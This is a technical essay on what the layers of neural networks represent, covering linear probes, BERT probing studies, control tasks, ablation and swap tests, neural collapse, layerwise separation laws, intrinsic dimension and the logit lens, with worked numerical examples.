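I(answer; h₂) ≤ I(answer; h₁) ≤ I(answer; input)

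A deterministic layer, taken as a whole, can at best preserve what the previous one held about the answer.

Information can become easier for a later step to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same photograph as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but someone on the savannah could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph.

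In the XOR network, for example, the input and the hidden layer each contain one bit of information about the answer. But the best linear classifier on the inputs gets three of the four cases right, while one on the hidden values gets all four.

How easily the answer can be read from a layer depends on the classifier. A powerful enough classifier could read it from the pixels, as the whole network does. Linear classifiers are a natural choice because the network's output step is linear and each unit in the network starts by taking a weighted sum.

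### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio named such a classifier a probe. For the activations hₖ of layer k, it computes

p = softmax(Whₖ + b)

where p contains a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts W and b to make the right labels as probable as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's error on new inputs then measures how well a linear classifier can separate the labels at that layer. This training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

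They applied probes to two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. A probe that read every activation in a ResNet-50 layer would be too large, so they averaged each feature map over the image and gave the probe one number per map. With 1,000 classes, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

| Residual blocks of ResNet-50 | Numbers the probe receives | Probe's error, first to last block |
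|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The comparison slightly favours later layers, because their probes receive more numbers. Averaging over the image also discards information about where features appear, which may matter more in early layers. But neither effect explains why the error fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks in which the probe always received 1,024 numbers. In Inception v3, where the probes received 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer, the error also fell smoothly with depth.

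The steady improvement is a by-product of training, since the loss only requires the classes to be separable at the last layer. It isn't guaranteed. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

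These results support premise 2 for one property, the answer the network learned to give. Researchers can also probe for properties that nobody trained the network to output, as most probing work on language models does.

### Syntax and meaning in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether its layers follow the same order as the separate steps in older language software. That software first labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then worked out the grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing.

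Their probes received only the vectors for the words they had to label, such as "Toronto", which could be a city or a sports team. Scores can therefore improve in later layers because attention has brought in information from the rest of the sentence, as well as because information has become easier to read.

For each task they trained a series of probes. Probe 0 saw only the starting vectors, probe 1 could also use layer 1, and so on. The gain from layer l is

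Δₗ = score of probe l − score of probe l−1

and the "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

(1Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ + 3Δ₃ + …) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + …)

Suppose four probes score 80, 86, 89 and 90. The gains are 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. A second measure was which layers got the most weight when a probe could use a weighted mixture of all of them.

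On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. The order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", so a supposedly later step had changed the result of an earlier one.

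Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these measurements but disputed the interpretation. Some tasks involve words that are far apart, and longer distances tend to need later layers whatever the task. Among examples of similar length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities at every length. But dependencies appeared to come later if the test set had only long dependencies and short names. Varying the lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. This is a serious problem for any exact order, although the data still rule out most of the 5,040 possible rankings.

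Later work supports a looser version. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. In the 56 probing studies that reported a location, the middle layers were most often the best place to read syntax. The review describes a gradual, overlapping change across layers, not a strict sequence of steps. Its evidence is skewed toward BERT, which accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included.

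Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, without training probes. They collected pairs of sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and pairs of paraphrases. They measured how well the model's representations of the first sentences matched those of their partners, on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0. Sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Meaning therefore becomes more prominent after the early layers without replacing syntax.

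*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) finds a similar tendency in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. In early layers, a geometric property of the vectors largely separates function words from words with more meaning of their own, with a correlation of up to 0.8. The separation fades in deeper layers.

Some information becomes harder to read in deeper layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and for its dictionary form, which is "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy for the dictionary form fell with depth in every family of models, and in Turkish it dropped from 95% to 25%. Because one property can stay readable while another fades, a single scale of "richness" can't describe such a representation.

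### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may show only that the probe has learned the task. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

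They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word after another. These are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. This is a good reason to prefer linear or very small probes, though they may miss some things. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, while the simplest probe scored 89.0%. But the more powerful probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from ELMo.

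Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut for guessing parts of speech. Small differences in accuracy between layers are therefore weak evidence about where a network represents a property.

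*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks don't isolate the probe as well as they appear to. Its method, which uses prompts instead of an ordinary classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best. The objection seems partly right to me, because random tags are determined by word identity, so a layer that encodes word identity clearly will make the control task easier for every probe.

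The choice of control matters for the same reason. Li and Subramani found selectivity close to zero for dictionary forms and between 40 and 60 points for inflection. The result for dictionary forms is less negative than it looks, because a word's dictionary form is almost a fixed label, much like the random labels in the control.

A control works best when it targets the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a vector came. As a control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat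 this control.

### What untrained networks can do

A selective probe may still be reading something that the network never learned. Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature was the value of one input, and a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights mix the inputs, but a probe can often undo the mixing. For instance, if two hidden units have the values h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, then h₁ − h₂ = x₁.

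Layers with random weights can make a property easier to read. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. A rise in linear separability with depth therefore does not by itself show that the layers have learned anything. Training seems to matter more on ImageNet. The probes on Inception v3 were wrong about 100% of the time at first, although probes that train alongside a network would start badly in any case.

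*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. When there is no real effect, about one test in twenty still finds one at the usual threshold. The paper reproduced the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT, in which some activations appeared to track whether a film review was positive.

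A correction for the number of tests removes that error, but not the problem that random networks preserve real information about their inputs. The paper therefore compares each trained network with 100 randomised copies and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / 101

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

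The third test concerned geography. Earlier research had predicted a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations at its name. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the starting vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With randomised layers above them, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while with the trained layers it stayed somewhat higher. So the layers contribute something, but comparing the results only with guessing would have overstated their contribution by including what the starting vectors already contained.

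### A property with no effect on the output

Even a property that training put into a layer may play no part in the prediction. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. Graichen and colleagues' review gives a reason for this caution, since probes recovered different kinds of syntax about equally well, but the models performed much better on some kinds than on others.

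A small network shows how a property can be perfectly readable and have no effect. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its task is to report x₁:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

output = (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2

| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Probe for x₂: (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe recovers x₂ without error, and both hidden units vary with it. But the output depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂, in which x₂ cancels out. Replacing both units with their average, (h₁ + h₂)/2, confirms this. The hidden values become 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. No classifier can recover x₂ from these values, but the output is still right every time.

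Setting the whole unit h₁ to zero changes three of the four outputs because it removes part of the information about x₁. Since h₁ also varies with x₂, this result could wrongly suggest that the network uses x₂.

### Removing or swapping a property

In a real network, researchers can't tell from the weights what cancels out, so they change the activations and observe the effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not reliably indicate whether BERT used it.

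The simplest kind of removal takes out one direction. If v is the direction and h the activation vector, the new vector is

h − (h·v / |v|²)v

which has no component along v. For the result to mean much, a newly trained probe should no longer find the property, because it may also be readable along other directions. Removing an unrelated direction should do less damage. And the change in the output should have something to do with the property, since almost any large enough disturbance makes a network worse.

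Acevedo and colleagues used this operation on DeepSeek-V3, taking v to be the average vector of other sentences with the same grammatical pattern. Removing it greatly reduced the similarity between the representations of sentences with the same grammar. Removing the average for a different pattern generally reduced it less, although the effect in the middle layers was surprisingly strong in one version of the test, which they don't explain. They measured only this similarity and not the model's output, so the experiment shows how DeepSeek-V3 encodes syntax but not whether its predictions depend on that encoding.

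Li and Subramani's steering experiment has the same limit. They added a vector meant to turn a past tense into an "-ing" form and counted it a success if their probe's prediction changed. In the small network above, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ changes the probe's prediction of x₂ from 0 to 1 without changing the output.

Correlations in the data can mislead researchers even when they measure the output. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the examples used to train the probe. The hidden values are then always (0, 1) or (2, 1), and a probe can read x₂ from h₁ alone. But h₁ also carries x₁, so fixing h₁ at its average of 1 makes the output ½ for both inputs, and x₂ wrongly appears essential.

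Removal can also miss a property that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries X. Only removing both shows that the output depends on them. Similarly, when one component of a language model is removed, others can compensate for it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

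Swapping can reveal effects that removal misses. If X is 0, setting A to the value it would have if X were 1 changes the output to 1. Swapping also tests a more specific prediction, that the output will become the right answer for the new value rather than just get worse. This is why the result was convincing when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California and the model answered "Sacramento".

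But a swap can create an effect that doesn't normally occur. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that is otherwise inactive. This risk is greater when researchers search for the direction that gives the best result. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible search can make even a random network appear to follow a proposed algorithm. Swap tests, like probes, therefore need an untrained network as a baseline. They also need a limit on how freely researchers can choose what to swap.

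## How the last layers separate the answers

Premise 3, that a single linear map can read the answer from the last representation, is trivially true of any network that answers correctly. This leaves open how far apart the classes end up, and whether they separate a little at every layer or mostly near the end. The accuracy of a linear probe isn't enough to answer these questions either, because it measures how many examples fall on the wrong side of a boundary but not how far the others are from it. Researchers therefore also measure how the activations are arranged.

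### Scatter within and between classes

Take one layer's activations for many labelled inputs. Each class c has a mean vector μ_c, and all the inputs together have a global mean μ. If the classes are the same size, two numbers summarise the arrangement:

S_W = average of ‖h − μ_c‖² over all inputs

S_B = average of ‖μ_c − μ‖² over all classes

The within-class scatter, S_W, measures how far inputs lie from the mean of their own class, and the between-class scatter, S_B, measures how far apart the class means are. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio S_W/S_B, which is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others.

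Suppose a layer represents two cats as (3, 1) and (7, 4) and two dogs as (1, 3) and (4, 7). The next layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (3, 1), (7, 4) | (2, 0), (3, 0) |
| Dogs | (1, 3), (4, 7) | (0, 2), (0, 3) |
| Mean of the cats | (5, 2.5) | (2.5, 0) |
| Mean of the dogs | (2.5, 5) | (0, 2.5) |
| S_W | 6.25 | 0.25 |
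| S_B | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| S_W/S_B | 2 | 0.08 |

Before the layer, the first cat differs from the cats' mean by 2 in one coordinate and 1.5 in the other, so its squared distance from that mean is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. The other three animals are at the same squared distance from their own class means. Each class mean differs from the global mean by 1.25 in both coordinates, so its squared distance is 3.125. The layer shrinks the clusters but keeps the class means the same distance apart, so the ratio falls 25-fold.

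The ratio and a linear probe measure different things. A linear classifier gets all four animals right both before and after, since x₁ is larger than x₂ only for cats. The hidden layer of the XOR network makes the answers linearly separable, but its ratio is 10, because (0, 0) and (2, 1) have the same answer but lie far apart.

### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network gets every training image right. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is still 0.105, and training can reduce it by making the network more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last layer during this period. They trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, and found that four things tend to happen together:

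- The activations for each class converge on the class mean, so within-class scatter becomes negligible compared with between-class scatter.
- The class means, measured from the global mean, become equally long and equally spaced, at the widest angle possible.
- The output step's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

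In neural collapse, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The means of two classes point in opposite directions, those of three form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angles are about 96°, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they would be very close to 90°.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the output weights are optimal for the activations. The step from weights to nearest means takes one line of algebra. Measuring everything from the global mean,

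‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last once the class means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·μ_c. If the weights are proportional to the means, the class with the nearest mean also has the largest logit.

For these networks, premise 3 holds in a stronger form than the architecture guarantees. If the trained output step were replaced with a rule that picks the class whose average training activation is nearest to the input's activation, the answer would usually be the same.

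The benefits are less certain. After the networks stopped making training errors, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points by the end of training. But on ImageNet it fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet and from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet, while VGG improved from 47.3% to 50.1%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the test images did not collapse the way the training images did.

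### Going back through the layers

Neural collapse concerns only the last layer before the output step. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) made similar measurements throughout a six-layer MLP, a VGG11 and a ResNet18. Within-class scatter fell steadily over the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening to the end of the network. So each class was mostly drawn together in the early layers, and the later layers mainly moved the classes apart.

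They also checked how often the nearest class mean at each layer matched the network's final answer on the training images. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), the two agreed completely at fairly early layers. For CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they agreed only in the final layers. CIFAR100 was also an exception to the main pattern because its within-class scatter did not clearly fall during training.

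He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more precise regularity with a slightly different measure. Let Σ_W and Σ_B be matrices that record the two kinds of scatter in every direction. Their "separation fuzziness" is

D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that also works for matrices without one. With two classes of equal size, D is the within-class scatter along the line through the two class means, divided by S_B. Scatter at right angles to that line doesn't count. For the cats and dogs, D is 0.04 both before and after the layer, because all the scatter that the layer removed was at right angles.

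If D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw input, the fuzziness after l layers is approximately

D_l ≈ ρˡD₀

for some ρ between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. Fuzziness therefore halves about every 3.45 layers. If it starts at 100, it is 82 after one layer, 37 after five, 13 after ten and 2.2 after nineteen. Each layer removes the same fraction of what is left, so the early layers remove much more in absolute terms.

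He and Su suggest that equal fractions might be useful because they make the total reduction in fuzziness least sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose two layers together have to reduce the fuzziness to 1/16 of its starting value, or 0.0625. Each layer could multiply it by 1/4, or one could multiply it by 1/2 and the other by 1/8. If small changes to the weights then raise each factor by 0.01, the equal split gives 0.0676 and the unequal one 0.0689. This advantage doesn't explain how training produces the law.

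The evidence for the law is narrow. By default, the experiments used 1,000 training images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and He and Su chose the learning rate that gave the best fit to the law. The law did not hold without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations across a batch of examples. In residual networks, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It was less clear in ResNet18 and did not hold for BERT.

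In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) learned more about when it fails. They varied how non-linear a network was and how much randomness its training had, for example from wrong labels, small batches or dropout, which switches off random units. With strong non-linearity and little randomness, the later layers did most of the separating. Adding randomness spread the separation more evenly across the layers, and in more nearly linear networks, a lot of randomness made the early layers do most of it.

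Shi and colleagues compare this to a row of blocks joined by springs, with a force pulling on the block at the output end. Friction absorbs some of the pull, so the springs near the input stretch less, but shaking the row helps the blocks move. The analogy reproduces the pattern well, though they did not derive it from a network's equations. In their experiments on MNIST, the networks whose layers contributed equally to separating the classes had the highest test accuracy. He and Su's law therefore seems to describe one kind of well-tuned classifier, and other networks can separate their classes well without following it.

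### Why each layer might remove a constant fraction

Wang and colleagues proved a similar law for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear step between layers. Such a network can compute only a single linear map overall, but training still spreads the work over its layers. Under their assumptions, each layer stretches the directions that distinguish the classes by about n^(1/2L), where n is the number of training examples per class and L is the number of layers. It multiplies most other directions by roughly ε, which is at most 1. The ratio S_W/S_B uses squared distances, so each layer multiplies it by about

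ε²/n^(1/L)

With 4,096 examples per class, six layers and ε = ½, each layer doubles the useful directions, halves the others, and reduces the ratio about 16-fold. For the angles between class means, the only proven result is that a lower bound on the separation rises in equal steps.

The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, that each input has at least as many numbers as there are examples, and that training has found weights of a particular balanced form. More fundamentally, linear layers can't make inseparable classes separable, so the theorem applies only once the classes are already separable.

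Much of what later layers do in small classifiers may be to compress classes that are already linearly separable. Wang and colleagues trained two seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU throughout and the other with three ReLU layers followed by four linear ones. In both networks, a linear probe could classify the training images almost perfectly after the first few layers, and the remaining layers then compressed each class. The linear layers did so in much the same way as the ReLU layers.

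### A sharp transition near the output

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) reported, by contrast, that ResNet152 groups photographs by class mostly in its last layers. They ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through the network, found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at many of the layers, and counted how many were in the same class. The average share was still only 10% at layer 142, then rose to 72% over the last ten or so layers. In ten other convolutional networks, the share also stayed flat for many layers and then rose steeply.

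To see what happened in earlier layers, they looked for peaks in the density of the data, meaning regions where many photographs have similar activations. The input had two large peaks, which roughly separated light pictures from dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into one. At layer 97 there were two again, but now one held mostly animals and the other mostly man-made objects. These two still contained 97% of the photographs at layer 142. By layer 148 they had split into peaks for groups such as birds, insects and ships, and close to the output there were peaks for single classes.

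This is good evidence for a hierarchy of categories, from general to specific, because the network separates animals from objects long before it groups photographs of the same species together. This hierarchy is different from the one in the usual account, which consists of edges, parts and objects.

The sharp transition seems to contradict the gradual improvement that probes and scatter measures find. Much of the conflict comes from what each method counts, as the example with cats and dogs shows:

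| Measure | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Separation fuzziness, D | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| S_W/S_B | 2 | 0.08 |
| Animals whose nearest neighbour is in the same class | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Before the layer, the first cat is 5 units from the other cat but only 2.8 from the nearest dog. A linear classifier can ignore the direction in which the two cats differ, but which point is nearest depends on distance in every direction. Similarly, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 was already down to 51% with three blocks remaining. A probe can therefore read a lot about the class from a network's layers before photographs of the same class become neighbours.

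Counting neighbours also makes gradual changes look sudden. Suppose the distance from one cat to the nearest other cat is 10, 9, 8 and 7 at four successive layers, while the distance to the nearest dog stays at 7.5. The cat's nearest neighbour is a dog at the first three layers and a cat at the fourth, although the distance between the cats fell by the same amount each time.

Doimo and colleagues give two further reasons for the difference. First, some measures of similarity between layers register broad categories such as "animal", which form in the middle of the network, as progress towards the final answer. Second, earlier studies mostly used simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose classes don't form a deep hierarchy. He and Su, and Parker and colleagues, also used small images of this kind. Measuring fuzziness at every layer of ResNet152 on ImageNet would show how much of the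 difference comes from the measure and how much from the data.

A late transition is a property of convolutional classifiers more than of deep networks in general. Doimo (2025) reports in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet also goes from general to specific categories, but more gradually, with peaks already appearing in the middle layers. In iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images without labels, photographs of the same class are neighbours in the middle of the network.

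### Intrinsic dimension rises and then falls

A layer also has an intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it.

One common method, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the radius to the power d. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is therefore 1/2ᵈ, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN uses this relationship to estimate d from the measured distances.

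In 2019 Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers of image classifiers and then falls towards the output. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found the same rise and fall with three estimators in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets. By this measure, the middle of a classifier is richest and the last layer is among the poorest, which fits poorly with premise 2.

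The fall is easy to understand, since a classifier can discard every difference between images of the same class. The rise is harder to explain. Extra dimensions may help make the classes separable, or the rise may be partly an artefact, as Cagnetta and colleagues suggest. Suppose photographs differ enormously in brightness and only slightly in everything else. Their activations then lie nearly along a line, and the estimated intrinsic dimension is close to 1. If a layer removes brightness, the smaller differences become visible and the estimate goes up, even though the layer has removed a dimension. In the synthetic data of the Random Hierarchy Model, no direction varies far more than the others, and intrinsic dimension only fell with depth.

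Some evidence suggests that image networks do remove such properties. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much information single units in VGG-16 carry about different properties of a picture. Information about brightness dropped sharply in the first layers. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer, and about the orientation of edges at the fifth. By the late layers, units carried less information about contrast and orientation than units in an untrained network did. The edges that early layers detect are thus largely missing from late units, as one would expect if later layers use them and then discard them. The researchers also found a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension across four visual areas of the rat brain.

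### Separating the wrong things

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large image networks can fit random labels with no training errors. The last layer of such a network must have made the random classes linearly separable, even though, as Doimo notes, the network does no better than guessing on new images. Its "cats" might be a mixture of trucks, frogs and ships. Separation on the training images therefore doesn't show that a network has found meaningful features. This is a problem for much of the evidence on layers, because Parker and colleagues and He and Su measured separation on training images. One has to test the features on new images to find out whether they are meaningful.

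Even when the labels are right, separating the classes can discard useful detail. If neural collapse were complete, a spaniel and a terrier in the class "dog" would have the same last-layer activations, and no later classifier could tell them apart. Engineers sometimes avoid this by adding a few extra layers during training and removing them before using the network for something else. Wang and colleagues argue that this works because the strongest compression happens in the extra layers, which leaves more detail in the layers before them. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) add that separating the classes too strongly can lead to overfitting on the original task.

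In practice, collapse is often incomplete. From the last layer of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues could reconstruct much of the family tree of the animal classes, in which mammals were separate from reptiles, birds and insects, and similar dog breeds were close together. They couldn't have done this after full collapse, because every class would be equally far from every other.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

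In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that training has two phases. The layers first gain information about the right answer, then slowly lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this loss was why networks do well on new data. A year later Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this. They found that networks could do well on new data without the second phase, which depended on the choice of non-linear function and generally did not appear with ReLU.

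The dispute arises partly because estimates of information can depend on rounding. In the example with cats and dogs, the four animals have four different activation vectors before and after the layer, so the layer preserves all 2 bits of information about which animal it is. But if we first sort the activations into squares two units wide, the two cats share one square after the layer and the two dogs share another, so the estimate falls from 2 bits to 1. It falls because the clusters have become tighter, which the scatter ratio measures directly. The dispute therefore undermines the claim that this compression is a loss of information that makes networks generalise, but not the evidence that classifiers compress each class.

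### From classes to next tokens

Most of these results, including the recent ones, come from networks that assign images to a fixed list of classes. Neural collapse can't occur in the same form in a typical language model. Equally spaced means for C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions, but the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 classes, one for each token, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The training error can't reach zero either, because the same text can continue in different ways. For example, "a cup of" may precede "tea" in one document and "coffee" in another.

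In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) nevertheless report a counterpart to their earlier law. They represented each token by its index in the vocabulary, used linear regression to predict the next token's index from each layer's activations, and calculated the share of the variance left unexplained. This share fell by a roughly constant factor per layer in many models, including some that aren't transformers, but not in T5, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Using the same method, they found that information about the current token faded with depth.

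The regularity is interesting, but the measure is strange. Index numbers are largely arbitrary, but a regression treats token 500 as close to token 501 even if the two are unrelated. The effect can also be tiny. In GPT-1, which has 12 layers, the factor was about 0.993, so the unexplained share fell by only about 7% between the first layer and the last. This is weak evidence that every layer contributes equally to the prediction.

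The predicted tokens change less evenly across layers. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied a lens to each layer and found that the correct next token typically emerges around the middle of the network, and that later layers mostly raise its probability.

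## Reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer

A language model computes next-token probabilities only once, after its last layer. When researchers report that the right token emerges halfway through, they have converted an intermediate vector into probabilities themselves, using a method called a lens. Three lenses are in common use, and they can give different probabilities for the same vector, so a claim about what a model "predicts" at layer 10 depends on the lens as well as the model.

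### The logit lens

The final logits depend on the vector at layer l and on everything that later layers add to it:

logits = W_U norm(hₗ + later additions)

Here W_U is the unembedding and norm is the last layer norm. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

This readout therefore gives the output the model would produce if it stopped at layer l. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes this as assuming that the remaining layers contribute zero.

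The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* and tried it on GPT-2. Given the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early readout completed the last word as "autoreceptor" and a later one correctly completed it as "autoregressive". Very early readouts were sometimes nonsense, but by the middle of the network the top token was usually a reasonable guess. The token the model had just read almost vanished from the readouts after the first layer. The blogger speculated that GPT-2 mostly works by turning each input into a guess about the next token almost at once and then improving that guess.

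One of the post's examples fits this idea poorly. The text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and gave one meaning of the word. Its second sentence began "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly continued with "plasma". The repetition makes the word easy to predict, but it reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The readouts alone don't show whether attention copied the word over late or the vector held it earlier in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

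nostalgebraist also explained why the lens might not work at all. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and do exactly the same computation in the rotated coordinates. Nothing would be lost, but multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding would give gibberish. Residual connections discourage this, because a layer that adds a small change leaves most of the vector as it was.

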